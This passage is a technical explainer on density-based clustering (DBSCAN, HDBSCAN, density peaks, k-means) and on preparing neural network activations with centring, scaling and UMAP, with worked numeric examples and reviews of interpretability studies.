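A group grows from neighbour to neighbour, so it can curve, branch or surround another group. Ester and colleagues drew three sets of points in the plane, each with four groups, and compared DBSCAN with CLARANS, which assigns every point to the nearest of k representative points. They set k to four, but CLARANS still split large groups and groups that lay close to others. DBSCAN found all four groups in each set, as judged by eye.

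DBSCAN's weakness is that it uses the same radius everywhere. For example, nine points at 0, 1, 2, at 6, 7, 8, and at 30, 35, 40 could reasonably be split into three groups, since the last three are spread out but far from the rest. With MinPts = 3, however, no single radius finds all three groups, because DBSCAN needs a radius of at least 5 to find the sparse group, and any radius of 4 or more merges the two dense ones.

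Ester and colleagues recognised this problem and recommended choosing the radius to suit the sparsest group. To find this radius, the user plots each point's distance to its fourth nearest neighbour in descending order and looks for where the curve first flattens. If this radius merges two denser groups, the user can run DBSCAN again inside the merged group with a higher MinPts. Ester and colleagues tested the method on points in the plane and left high-dimensional spaces to future work.

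### HDBSCAN

*Density-Based Clustering Based on Hierarchical Density Estimates* (Campello, Moulavi and Sander, 2013) introduced HDBSCAN, which removes DBSCAN's radius setting. HDBSCAN finds the groups that DBSCAN would find at every possible radius, except that it treats border points as noise. It then selects the groups that persist over the widest range of densities. The two remaining settings are a number of neighbours, k, and a minimum group size, m. The example with seven points uses k = 2 and m = 3.

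The **core distance** of a point x, written core(x), is the distance from x to its k-th nearest other point. It is small where the points are crowded.

| Point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core distance | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

**Mutual reachability distance.** HDBSCAN replaces the distance between two points with

d_mreach(a, b) = max{core(a), core(b), d(a, b)}.

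The mutual reachability distance between two points is the smallest radius at which both are core points and each lies in the other's neighbourhood. Points 0 and 1 are 1 apart, but the core distance of 0 is 2, so their mutual reachability distance is 2. Every other pair within a group of three also has a mutual reachability distance of 2. Point 6 is 4 away from both 2 and 10.

According to the documentation for hdbscan, a Python library, this step is meant to keep stray points from linking separate groups. If an algorithm joins points by ordinary distance, a single stray point between two groups can connect them. Under the new distance, a stray point's distance to any other point is at least its own core distance, which is large.

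**Minimum spanning tree.** Treat the points as the nodes of a network, with an edge between every pair whose weight is their mutual reachability distance. The minimum spanning tree is the set of edges that connects all the points with the smallest total weight. Here it has six edges:

- 0–1, 1–2, 10–11 and 11–12, each with weight 2
- 2–6 and 6–10, each with weight 4

(The edge 0–2 also has weight 2 and could replace 0–1 or 1–2.)

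HDBSCAN now removes the edges from heaviest to lightest. Once it has removed every edge heavier than ε, the points still connected form the groups DBSCAN would find at radius ε. Removing the two edges of weight 4 leaves {0, 1, 2}, {6} and {10, 11, 12}. Removing the edges of weight 2 then breaks up both groups of three.

**Condensed tree.** Most removals in a large dataset only detach a point or two from the edge of a group, so HDBSCAN ignores any piece with fewer than m points. If only one piece is large enough, HDBSCAN treats it as the same group with some points missing. If two or more are large enough, the group splits and each of them becomes a new group. This produces a much smaller tree. For the seven points, the tree has a root, which is the undivided set, and two branches, {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12}. Point 6 drops out at the split.

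**Stability.** HDBSCAN measures density by λ = 1/ε, which rises as the radius shrinks. The stability of a group C is

S(C) = Σ (λ_x − λ_birth),

where the sum runs over the points x in C. Here λ_birth is the density at which C separates from its parent, and λ_x is the density at which x leaves C, either by dropping out or because C itself splits or breaks up. A group therefore scores highly if it has many members and they stay together over a wide range of densities.

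Each group of three appears at λ = 1/4 and breaks up at λ = 1/2, so its stability is 3 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 0.75. The undivided set exists from λ = 0 and splits at λ = 1/4, so its stability is 7 × 1/4 = 1.75.

**Selection.** The last step chooses the groups with the highest total stability, on condition that no chosen group contains another. HDBSCAN starts at the smallest groups and works up the tree, giving each group the larger of two values:

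Ŝ(C) = max{S(C), sum of Ŝ over the groups C splits into}.

If cluster C's stability is at least as large as the total stability of the clusters chosen below it, C replaces them. This comparison works only because a parent cluster's stability stops growing when the cluster splits. Campello and colleagues point out that an older measure, excess of mass, counts everything in the subgroups toward the parent's score, so the parent can never score lower than they do.

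In the published method, the root cannot be selected as a cluster. HDBSCAN therefore selects the two groups of three, with a total stability of 1.5, and labels 6 as noise.

### When one group is a possible answer

If the root is a candidate, its stability of 1.75 is higher than 1.5, so the result is one group of seven points. In the hdbscan library, the allow_single_cluster setting controls whether the root is a candidate, and it is off by default.

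Both answers are defensible, because the gaps on either side of 6 are only twice the core distance of the points at the ends of each group, and it is debatable whether that is enough to divide the set. With slightly wider gaps, as in 0, 1, 2, 7, 12, 13, 14, the root has a stability of 7 × 1/5 = 1.4 and the two groups have 0.9 each. Their total of 1.8 is higher than the root's stability, so the set divides under either setting.

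By default, HDBSCAN excludes the root, so it either returns at least two groups or labels every point as noise. It therefore cannot identify a layer's activations as a single group, even when they form one. An analyst who suspects that they do should run the algorithm both with the root excluded and with it allowed.

The selection rule also applies further down a tree, as in the example of the nine points on which DBSCAN failed. With the same k and m, the first split separates the six dense points from the sparse group at a distance of 22. The six then split into two groups of three at a distance of 4. As a single cluster, the six have a stability of 6 × (1/4 − 1/22), or about 1.23. The two smaller groups have 0.75 each, or 1.5 in total, so HDBSCAN keeps them instead. The sparse group has a stability of only 0.16, but there is no other candidate cluster on its branch, so HDBSCAN selects it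 too and finds all three groups.

This result is also sensitive to small changes. If 6, 7 and 8 move one step to the left, the six dense points score about 1.74 as one group and 1.0 as two, so HDBSCAN returns one group. The condensed tree still contains both groupings, but an analyst who reads only the final labels would miss the split into two.

A different selection rule keeps the leaves of the tree, which are its smallest groups, regardless of their stability. Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) report in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers* that the leaf rule left more points unassigned than the stability rule in a test on an image network's activations.

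### Degrees of membership

HDBSCAN can also give each member of a group a strength between 0 and 1. The hdbscan library divides the density at which the point leaves the group by the highest density at which any member leaves:

strength(x) = λ_x / λ_max.

In the seven-point example, all six members leave at λ = 1/2, so each has a strength of 1. Noise points have a strength of 0.

If the stray point is at 7 instead of 6, its two nearest other points are 10 and 11, so its core distance is still 4, but its distance to 2 is now 5. The set splits at a distance of 5 into {0, 1, 2} and {7, 10, 11, 12}, and 7 drops out of the second group at a distance of 4. Because 7 was a member when the group formed, it keeps the group's label, with a strength of (1/4)/(1/2) = 0.5, whereas at 6 the point was noise. When the members of a group seem to have nothing in common, it is worth checking whether the ones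 that don't fit have low strengths.

The library stores these strengths under the misleading name "probabilities". A strength of 0.5 means that the point dropped out of the group at half the density at which the last members did, not that it has an even chance of belonging.

### Checking the example against the software

The core distances above use the second nearest *other* point. Campello and colleagues count the point itself as its own first neighbour, so their setting for the same example would be 3. The two main Python implementations also differ in this way, according to scikit-learn's documentation. The min_samples setting in scikit-learn includes the point itself and should be 3 here, while the one in the hdbscan library does not and should be 2. McInnes, Astels and Healy describe the setting in the hdbscan source code as including the point, but the code looks up one more neighbour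 than the number given.

This difference can change the result completely. If a user sets a minimum group size of 3 in the hdbscan library and leaves min_samples unset, the library sets min_samples to 3 as well. Each point's core distance is then its distance to the *third* nearest other point, which lies outside its own group of three. The core distances rise to between 4 and 6, no removal leaves two pieces of three or more points, and the library labels all seven points as noise.

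Even with the right settings, the software treats point 6 differently from the published method. Campello and colleagues require edges of equal weight to be removed at the same time, which leaves point 6 on its own. The code in scikit-learn's *_tree.pyx* handles one edge at a time, so one of the two edges of weight 4 still attaches point 6 to a group when that group forms. Point 6 then drops out immediately, so it adds nothing to the group's stability, but it keeps the group's label with a strength of 0.5.

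The code for *hdbscan tree*, by McInnes, works the same way by default. It has an option that labels such points as noise, to match the original implementation. The option also lowers min_samples by 1 and raises the minimum group size by 1, so to get the answer worked out above with it, a user has to enter 3 for min_samples and 2 for the minimum group size.

Moving the stray point slightly, to 6.1, does not remove the tie, because its core distance of 4.1 becomes the weight of both its edges. Ties also occur in real data, since taking the maximum with a core distance gives many pairs exactly the same distance. fast-hdbscan's *Compatibility with HDSBCAN* compares a faster implementation with the original library on 100 random datasets. The adjusted Rand index was at or very near 1 for the vast majority but noticeably lower for a few, which the documentation attributes partly to ties. If a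 point changes group between two implementations, a tie may be the reason.

### How well HDBSCAN recovers known classes

Campello and colleagues compared HDBSCAN with two earlier density-based methods on eleven benchmarks with known classes, including gene measurements, images and text documents. HDBSCAN had the highest ARI, or tied for it, on nine of them. But its ARI ranged from 0.19 to 0.94, and it assigned from 47% to 100% of the items to groups.

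HDBSCAN's results differed widely on two of the text collections, even though both have five classes and over a thousand dimensions, and the researchers used the same settings and distance measure for both. It scored 0.90 and assigned 94% of the articles to clusters in the collection of 253 articles, but scored 0.19 and assigned only 48% in the collection of 945. High dimension alone does not rule out good results, and success on one collection is a poor predictor of success on another.

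### Density peaks

A second family of methods estimates the density at each point and finds the peaks. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) applies one of these methods to the layers of image networks, building on work by d'Errico and colleagues and by Rodriguez and Laio. The method's main advantage over HDBSCAN is that it tests statistically whether two peaks are really separate.

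The density at point i is

ρ_i = k / (N ω_d r_i^d),

where N is the number of points, r_i is the distance from i to its k-th nearest neighbour, d is the dimension of the data, and ω_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions (2 on a line, π in a plane). The formula divides the share of the data near i, which is k/N, by the volume that contains it.

Here, d is the *intrinsic* dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, although it occupies three-dimensional space. A layer in Doimo's networks can have around 100,000 activation values per image, but its intrinsic dimension is typically between 10 and 100, so volumes computed using the number of activation values as d would be useless.

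A point is a peak if it is denser than all its k nearest neighbours and is not among the k nearest neighbours of any denser point. Both conditions are necessary because point i can be one of point j's k nearest neighbours without j being one of i's. Every other point then takes the label of its nearest neighbour of higher density, so a chain of increasingly dense points connects it to a peak.

For the seven points, with k = 2 and d = 1, the densities are:

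| Point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density × 28 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The peaks are at 1 and 11. Point 6 is equally close to 2 and 10, so it can join either cluster, but it must join one because Doimo's procedure has no noise points.

### Testing the dip between two peaks

Random variation in a sample produces small peaks even where the underlying density is flat. To decide which peaks to keep, the method finds the densest point on the border between each pair of neighbouring groups, called the saddle point. A point i in one group is on the border if one of its k nearest neighbours, j, belongs to the other group and no other member of i's group is closer to j. The method then compares the peak's height with the saddle's.

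Doimo gives the statistical error of a density estimate, on a logarithmic scale, as

e = √((4k + 2) / (k(k − 1))).

Peak α merges with its neighbour β if

log ρ_α − log ρ_αβ < 2Z √(e_α² + e_αβ²),

where ρ_α is the density at the peak, ρ_αβ is the density at the saddle, and the analyst chooses Z to set the confidence level. Merging continues until every remaining peak stands far enough above its saddles.

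With k = 30, the value Doimo uses when k is fixed, e is about 0.37 and the right-hand side is about 1.06Z. At Z = 1, a peak survives only if it is at least 2.9 times as dense as the saddle, and at Z = 2 the minimum rises to 8.3 times.

In the seven-point example, point 6 is the saddle and each peak is four times as dense. With k = 2, the error is about 2.24 and the right-hand side is 6.3Z. The logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so the peaks merge unless Z is below about 0.22. The error formula is an approximation for larger k, so the exact figures are unreliable here, but it is still sensible to conclude that seven points are too few to establish that there are two groups. If a larger sample with k = 30 showed the same fourfold dip, the peaks would remain separate at Z = 1 and merge at Z = 2.

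HDBSCAN has no equivalent test of how easily chance could have produced a group. Its stability score only compares the group with the larger group it came from and with the smaller groups inside it. This is why HDBSCAN can divide the seven points confidently while the density-peak method finds no good evidence for a division.

The test does depend on the estimate of the intrinsic dimension. For a fixed k, the formula for ρ gives

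log ρ_α − log ρ_αβ = d × log(r_αβ / r_α),

where r_α and r_αβ are the distances to the k-th neighbour at the peak and at the saddle. The measured dip is therefore proportional to d, and overestimating d by 20% makes every dip look 20% deeper. In many dimensions, very small differences in distance also become decisive. At Z = 1 and k = 30, the distance at the saddle has to be about 11% greater than at the peak if d = 10, but only about 2% greater if d = 50.

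### Adapting the number of neighbours

If k is fixed, a small value makes the density estimates noisy, but a large value may extend the neighbourhood into regions where the density is different. Doimo also describes a method by Rodriguez and colleagues that chooses k separately for each point.

It starts with a small neighbourhood around point i and compares the density there with the density around the neighbour just outside it, j. Let V_i and V_j be the volumes that contain the k nearest neighbours of each. One model gives i and j separate densities, and the other gives them the same density. After fitting both, the difference between their log-likelihoods simplifies to

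k log[(V_i + V_j)² / (4 V_i V_j)].

This is zero when the volumes are equal and grows as they diverge. The neighbourhood expands until the difference passes a threshold with a p-value of 10⁻⁶, meaning that a difference this large would be extremely unlikely if the two densities were the same. Points in regions where the density is nearly constant therefore get large neighbourhoods and precise estimates. A final correction allows for a steady change in log density with distance from i.

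The saddles also show how the groups are related. Doimo defines the dissimilarity of two peaks as

S_αβ = log ρ_max − log ρ_αβ,

where ρ_max is the density of the highest peak. Two groups are similar if the saddle between them is high. Joining the most similar groups first, and averaging their log saddle densities with the remaining groups after each step, produces a tree. A group of cats and a group of dogs might join early, for example, and later join a group of vehicles. HDBSCAN's tree has a similar use, but it comes before the selection of groups, while this one connects groups that have already passed the test.

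### k-means and agglomerative clustering

k-means is probably the best-known clustering algorithm. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k (unrelated to the number of neighbours above), and the algorithm places k centres in the space, often at random. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. This reduces

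Σ_j Σ_(x in group j) ‖x − μ_j‖²,

the total squared distance between the points and their centroids μ_j, although the result can depend on where the centres start.

With k = 2, k-means divides the seven points into {0, 1, 2, 6} and {10, 11, 12}, or into {0, 1, 2} and {6, 10, 11, 12}. It must assign every point to a group, and in the first case including 6 moves the group's centroid from 1 to 2.25. With k = 3, 6 can form its own group. The boundary between two groups always lies halfway between their centroids, so every group is convex, meaning that it contains everything on the straight line between any two of its points. k-means therefore cannot separate a ring from a cluster at its centre, and it often splits long or curved groups.

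Agglomerative clustering is a type of hierarchical clustering, which Elman used to make his tree of 29 words. It starts with every point in its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups. It does not need the number of groups in advance, but it needs a rule for when to stop. Ester and colleagues note that it is hard to choose a stopping distance small enough to keep all the natural groups apart but large enough not to split any of them.

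The shapes of the groups depend on how the algorithm measures the distance between them. Single linkage uses the distance between their closest members, so it can follow a curve, but stray points between two groups can cause it to merge them. Using the average distance between their members favours compact groups. For the seven points, single linkage with a stopping distance between 1 and 4 gives two groups of three and leaves 6 on its own.

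HDBSCAN builds a single-linkage tree from mutual reachability distances. Campello and colleagues show that cutting this tree at one height gives the same groups as DBSCAN without border points. HDBSCAN adds a way to choose groups at different heights, so the analyst does not have to pick one cut for the whole dataset.

| Method | What determines the number of groups | Shapes | Must every point belong? | Seven-point example |
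|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBSCAN | Radius and MinPts | Any | No | Two groups, 6 is noise (radius from 1 to just under 4) |
| HDBSCAN | Stability, k and minimum size | Any | No | Two groups, 6 is noise (root excluded) |
| Density peaks | Significance test, with Z and k | Any | Yes | One group, unless Z is very low |
| k-means | The analyst | Convex | Yes | 6 joins one side if k = 2 |
| Single linkage | Stopping distance | Any | Yes, but groups of one are possible | Two groups, and 6 alone |

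Being able to leave points out is important when searching a model's activations. Many inputs may have nothing distinctive in common, and a method that assigns every input to a group will mix these in with the ones that do. But leaving points out also makes the results easier to overrate. For example, if HDBSCAN assigns 20% of the activations to neat groups, those groups don't describe the other 80%.

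### What the analyst still decides

The groups that clustering finds depend on choices the analyst makes, including how to measure distance. For example, the activation (1, 1) is closer to (2, 0) than to (10, 10) by ordinary Euclidean distance. By cosine distance, which compares only directions, it is closer to (10, 10), because both lie on the same line from the origin. Euclidean distance may therefore group inputs by the length of their activations even when length reflects something irrelevant, while cosine distance discards any information that length carries. Rescaling the components or reducing the number of dimensions can also change which points are close.

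The minimum group size determines how rare a concept the search can find. The hdbscan library's guide to choosing parameters recommends setting it to the size of the smallest grouping that the analyst would want to call a cluster. This is reasonable, but a small change in the minimum can change the result abruptly. If the minimum in the seven-point example rises from 3 to 4, with k still at 2 and the root excluded, neither side is large enough to be a group, and every point becomes noise.

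The groups also depend on which inputs are chosen, because a region's density depends on how many of those inputs fall there. If the minimum group size is 10, a concept with five examples among 100,000 texts will not form a group, even if the model represents it distinctly. Adding more examples of the concept could create the group without any change to the model.

In the density-peak method, the analyst chooses the confidence level, Z. A low value keeps more peaks, including some that result from chance, while a high value merges groups that may be real. HDBSCAN has no confidence level, but the analyst still chooses between the stability and leaf rules and decides whether to allow a single group. Both choices affect how finely HDBSCAN divides the data.

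If an analyst chooses these settings because they reproduce expected groups, the expectations partly serve as labels, and finding those groups is weaker evidence that the model's activations are organised that way. Expectations can also influence the choice of method. Allen and Rebello (2025), who clustered physics students' essays in *Exploring the Feasibility of Employing a Hybrid Machine Learning Method*, decided to combine k-means and HDBSCAN partly because each alone had missed many of the patterns they expected. This may be a good way to build a useful tool, but the evidence is stronger if the analyst fixes the settings in advance or reports the results for a range of them.

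## Preparing activations so that density can be measured

The examples so far placed a few points on a line, where crowded regions are easy to see. A layer's activations have hundreds or thousands of components, and without preparation a density-based method may find no crowded regions in them. HDBSCAN labelled every sample as noise when Tuononen and colleagues ran it on the raw activations of DeepRx, a network that decodes radio signals.

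### Why density is hard to estimate in many dimensions

Distances between activations become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose each component of an activation is drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1. With two components, the distance between two random activations averages 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.9, so some pairs are much closer than others. With 768 components, the distance averages 39 with a standard deviation of 1. Almost all pairs are between 37 and 41 apart, so hardly any stand out as close.

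Adding more data helps very slowly in high dimensions. The volume of a ball of radius r in d dimensions is proportional to r^d, so halving the distance between each point and its neighbours takes 2^d times as many points. That is 4 times as many in two dimensions, about 1,000 times in ten, and about 10¹⁵ times in fifty.

Density is easier to measure in real activations than in this case because their components are correlated. The relevant d is the intrinsic dimension, which can be far smaller than the number of components. If activations with 768 components all lay on a curved surface, distances between neighbours would vary as much as they do on a flat page.

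Facco and colleagues devised a way to estimate intrinsic dimension from each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂. If the density is roughly constant nearby, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that extends to the second. The chance that r₁ is less than a fraction t of r₂ is therefore t^d, and it follows that

average of log(r₂ / r₁) = 1/d.

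In two dimensions, a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically about 65% farther away than its nearest, but in fifty dimensions it is only about 2% farther. Even the intrinsic dimensions that Doimo estimated for image networks are high enough to make density hard to measure.

### Sampling inputs and positions

In an early use of HDBSCAN on whole layers, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, clustered the activations of several image networks and looked at what the images in each group had in common. In the first layer of a network that classifies handwritten digits, they found separate groups for left-leaning, right-leaning and upright 1s. A late layer of ResNet-50 V2 had a group of images of people holding fish, which reflected the training data, where almost all the photographs of tench show a person holding the fish.

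The number of groups generally rose with the number of images. The groups also depended on which images were used. For example, a group of night scenes appeared in one network's training images but not in its test images.

Bäuerle and colleagues also had to decide whether to keep information about position. A convolutional layer computes each of its units at many places in an image, so the same animal produces a different activation at the top of the picture than at the bottom. Keeping the positions gave fewer groups than summarising each unit with one or two numbers. The choice of summary affected which images were grouped together. In an early layer of the Inception V3 network, using each unit's maximum grouped images that had artificial white backgrounds with images that merely had bright areas. Using the mean split the white-background images into three groups, and using both the mean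 and standard deviation put most of them in one.

For a transformer, the equivalent choice is which tokens to include. Tokens from the same text share a context, so taking many of them may produce groups that correspond to individual texts. Taking one or two per text reduces this risk but makes it easier to miss a concept that occupies only a few tokens.

### Removing the shared offset and setting the scale

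A layer's activations often have a large average vector. Centring subtracts this vector from each activation, which leaves the Euclidean distances between activations unchanged but can greatly change the angles between them. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Activations should therefore usually be centred before cosine distance is used.

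A component that ranges from 0 to 10 affects Euclidean distance far more than one that ranges from 0 to 1. Bäuerle and colleagues divided each unit's activations by their largest absolute value. They left zero where it was because zero can mean that a feature is absent. Tuononen and colleagues instead subtracted each channel's mean and divided by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean doesn't change Euclidean distances, so for that measure the two methods differ only in what they divide by. A disadvantage of dividing by the largest absolute value is that one extreme input can determine it.

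Neither method measures how much a component affects the rest of the network. As Bäuerle and colleagues point out, the weights of the next layer can shrink a large component or amplify a small one. Giving all components a similar range is a reasonable default, but it is still the analyst's choice.

### Normalising length

Dividing each activation by its length leaves only its direction. For two vectors u and v of length 1 with an angle θ between them,

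‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ,

so Euclidean distance then ranks pairs in the same order as cosine distance. This is useful when length reflects how strongly a concept is present and the analyst wants to know which concept it is.

Normalising can also amplify random variation. After centring, an activation close to the average becomes a very short vector, and its direction may mean little. Dividing it by its length moves it as far from the centre as every other point, and it may then fall into a cluster by chance.

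### What UMAP does to distances

The next step is to reduce the number of dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. It is simple and predictable, but it could discard a low-variance feature that the network uses, such as the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' network.

UMAP, which stands for uniform manifold approximation and projection, can follow curved structure. It finds each point's nearest neighbours in the original space and links point i to its neighbour j with the weight

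w(i→j) = exp(−(d(i, j) − ρ_i) / σ_i),

where ρ_i is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour and σ_i is a local scale. UMAP adjusts σ_i so that the weights from each point add up to the same total. It then combines the weights in the two directions and places the points in a space with fewer dimensions, pulling linked points together and pushing other pairs apart.

UMAP mostly preserves which points are neighbours, but it does not preserve density because it measures distances around each point relative to that point's own surroundings. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, whether it is 0.1 or 100 away. HDBSCAN run on UMAP's output therefore measures the density of UMAP's layout, which can be very different from the density of the activations.

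UMAP can also lose the width of a gap. If it links each of the points 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 and 9 to its two nearest neighbours, no link crosses the gap between 3 and 6. The same would be true if the gap were 300 wide. In either case, no links hold the two sides together, so UMAP may push them well apart. With four neighbours, links cross the gap because 6 is among the four nearest neighbours of 3. Similarly, UMAP can split a continuous curve into several groups if a few stretches are thinly sampled. Using many neighbours makes such breaks less likely but can blur small groups together.

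The main argument for using UMAP is that HDBSCAN works much better on its output. UMAP only has to find each point's neighbours, which is easier than estimating density in hundreds of dimensions. But it finds them using distances in the original space, so if those distances are unreliable, the neighbours will be too.

In experiments by Tuononen and colleagues, HDBSCAN labelled all the raw DeepRx activations as noise. After UMAP reduced the activations to 15 dimensions, HDBSCAN could assign all of them to groups for at least one layer and one combination of settings, but other layers and settings gave erratic results. On activations that the researchers had already normalised and summarised, UMAP generally increased both the number of groups and the number of noise points. They ended up using UMAP only for visualisation.

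A group that appears only after UMAP is therefore weak evidence of a group in the activations. Clustering in the original space avoids this problem but may miss real groups.

Another option is to train the network so that distances are meaningful. Teufel and Friederich (2024), in *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning*, did this for a network that predicts molecular properties. They added a training objective that brings similar fragments of molecules close together, then looked for dense groups. Without this objective, they argue, a network that sorts inputs into three classes would tend to form only three clusters, one per class. The approach is suited to discovering chemical rules, but it cannot show how an existing model arranges its inputs, because the added objective changes the arrangement.

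### Choosing the minimum group size

*Efficient Data Driven Mixture-of-Expert Extraction from Trained Networks* (2025) uses HDBSCAN to find groups of token activations in each hidden layer. It compares the minimum group size to a blurring filter. Raising the minimum removes small groups and leaves broader ones.

Settings that are too fine can hide a simple concept. *Circuit Insights* (2025) applies HDBSCAN to the inputs that activate a single feature, grouping them by the parts of the model that contribute to the activation. One feature responded to colours, mostly of clothing. Fine settings produced one group for white clothing and another for green or black boxes and bags, and left white flowers, a grey mouse and a blue frock as outliers. A single group would have made it clearer that the feature was about colour.

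The right minimum also depends on sample size, because a group of five is a much larger share of 1,000 inputs than of 300,000. Bäuerle and colleagues found a minimum of five worked well for all their networks, but they judged this mainly by the number of groups and by looking at the images.

### Scoring the result with DBCV

Density-based clustering validation (DBCV), which Moulavi and colleagues introduced in 2014, scores a clustering without labels. It compares the sparsest link inside each group with the closest approach to another group:

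V(C) = (separation − sparseness) / max(separation, sparseness).

Sparseness is the longest link in a minimum spanning tree of the group's interior, and separation is the smallest distance between its interior and another group's interior. Both use a form of mutual reachability distance, so the score allows for curved groups. If a group's longest internal link is 1 and the nearest other group is 4 away, V is (4 − 1)/4, or 0.75. If the two lengths are swapped, V is −0.75.

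The overall DBCV score is an average of V across groups, weighted by each group's share of all points. Noise points count toward the total but add nothing to the score, so two groups that each score 0.75 but together contain only 40% of the points give a DBCV of 0.3. An unweighted average would be 0.75 and would not reflect the 60% of points left out as noise.

DBCV has two weaknesses here. An analyst cannot tell from a score calculated after UMAP whether UMAP created the gaps. And if the analyst chooses the settings that maximise DBCV, the final value is partly a result of that search.

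### Four vision transformers

*Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2024) makes the most thorough use of UMAP and HDBSCAN together. It studies four vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. The four have the same architecture but were trained differently. One was trained to classify labelled images, CLIP to match images with text, DINO to give consistent outputs for altered views of an image, and MAE to fill in missing pixels.

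Vielhaben and colleagues took a quarter of the ImageNet training set, spread across all 1,000 classes. From each image they used either the summary token or one patch token averaged over a four-by-four block, and they chose patch tokens near the centre more often. This gave 315,770 activations per layer, or about 316 per class. They considered density-based clustering infeasible in the original 768 dimensions, so they used UMAP, with 30 neighbours, to reduce the activations to 50 dimensions, the most that HDBSCAN could handle in practice.

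They set the minimum group size to 50 and kept the leaves of HDBSCAN's tree. They set min_samples fairly low, at 20, because they expected their sample to cover some groups too thinly. They tuned the settings to maximise DBCV across models and layers, weighting groups by size, but reported an unweighted average alongside the noise rate.

DBCV was moderate and similar across the models. Noise rates were fairly high but fell in later layers. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest that denser sampling might reveal groups among some of the points labelled as noise, but the computation required by UMAP and HDBSCAN limited the number of activations they could use. They also warn that ImageNet's limited variety can make it hard to tell what a group represents. For example, a group based on a colour might contain only patches of dogs if nothing else in the sample has that colour.

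To test whether the groups were repeatable, they ran the procedure twice from different starting points. Agreement between the runs fell with depth and levelled off at around 0.84 in the late layers of most models. The measure is a version of the Rand index for partial memberships. It makes no correction for chance, so this score is not equivalent to an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 0.84. With the ordinary Rand index, two random divisions into ten equal groups agree on 82% of pairs, because most pairs are in different groups in both divisions. The chance level for partial memberships may be different, so it is unclear how much better than chance 0.84 is.

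Vielhaben and colleagues also checked the groups by comparing them across layers. Neighbouring layers should have similar representations, so for each layer they found the other layer whose groups matched best, and counted how often it was a neighbour. They compared their method with k-means, using the same number of groups, and with two linear methods: PCA, which uses single directions, and multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), which uses subspaces with several dimensions.

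| Tokens and method | Supervised | CLIP | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, PCA | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Patch, MCD | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Patch, k-means | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Patch, UMAP and HDBSCAN | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Summary, PCA | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Summary, MCD | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Summary, k-means | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
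| Summary, UMAP and HDBSCAN | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

UMAP and HDBSCAN did best overall, but k-means was close on patch tokens, averaging 0.90 to their 0.95. A difference of 0.1 there is about one layer. The gap was larger on summary tokens, at 0.90 to 0.73. The check shows that the groups change in a sensible order from layer to layer. This must be true if the groups reflect the representation, but it does not establish that any particular group is a concept.

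The groups changed from textures, shapes and object parts in the middle layers to more abstract categories in later layers. In CLIP, DINO and MAE, dogs were well separated from other subjects by layer 11, and in DINO and MAE the groups for necks, shoulders and legs were near one another. The supervised model was less organised by meaning at this layer. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that models trained with more supervision have less semantic structure, and suggest that a classifier might benefit from pushing similar classes apart.

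That conclusion rests partly on the least reliable results. From layer 8 onwards, UMAP preserved distances in the supervised model much less well, and repeated runs agreed less with each other, even though DBCV was high. Vielhaben and colleagues say the clustering is less trustworthy in these layers. Some of the apparent disorder could therefore come from UMAP.

### Clustering what drives a single unit

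Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, apply HDBSCAN without UMAP, and to a different kind of vector. They start from a single unit, or component of a layer, that responds to several unrelated things, such as dogs, violins and oceans. To separate these, they look at what makes the unit respond each time. If q is the previous layer's activation and W the unit's incoming weights, the contribution vector is

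c = W ⊙ q,

where ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. Apart from a constant, the entries of c add up to the unit's value before any further function is applied to it.

Suppose the weights are (1, 2, −1). The inputs (4, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1) both give the unit a value of 3, but their contribution vectors, (4, 0, −1) and (0, 4, −1), are almost at right angles. The contributions therefore distinguish two inputs that have the same unit value.

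This also addresses the problem of scale that Bäuerle and colleagues raised, at least for one unit, because each entry is weighted by its effect on that unit. But the groups describe the different ways of activating the unit, not how the whole layer arranges its inputs.

Bağcı and colleagues collected the tokens that activated each unit most strongly, up to 400,000 per unit in their main experiment on the image model DINOv2. They scaled the contribution vectors to length 1 and clustered them in their original 3,072 dimensions, with a minimum group size of 1,000. They then divided each unit's weights among new subunits, one per group. The subunits always add up to the original unit, so the model's output does not change.

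The comparison of clustering methods used two main measures, both given as percentages. The C-Score is the average similarity of the 100 images that activate a subunit most. SIM@1 measures how well a single named concept predicts the subunit's activation on new images.

| What was divided, and how | C-Score | SIM@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original units) | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| Weights, at random | 35.7 | 13.4 |
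| Contributions, k-means | 52.7 | 35.6 |
| Contributions, HDBSCAN (DUNE) | 64.9 | 34.1 |
| Raw activations, k-means | 78.6 | 27.3 |
| Raw activations, HDBSCAN | 80.1 | 25.7 |

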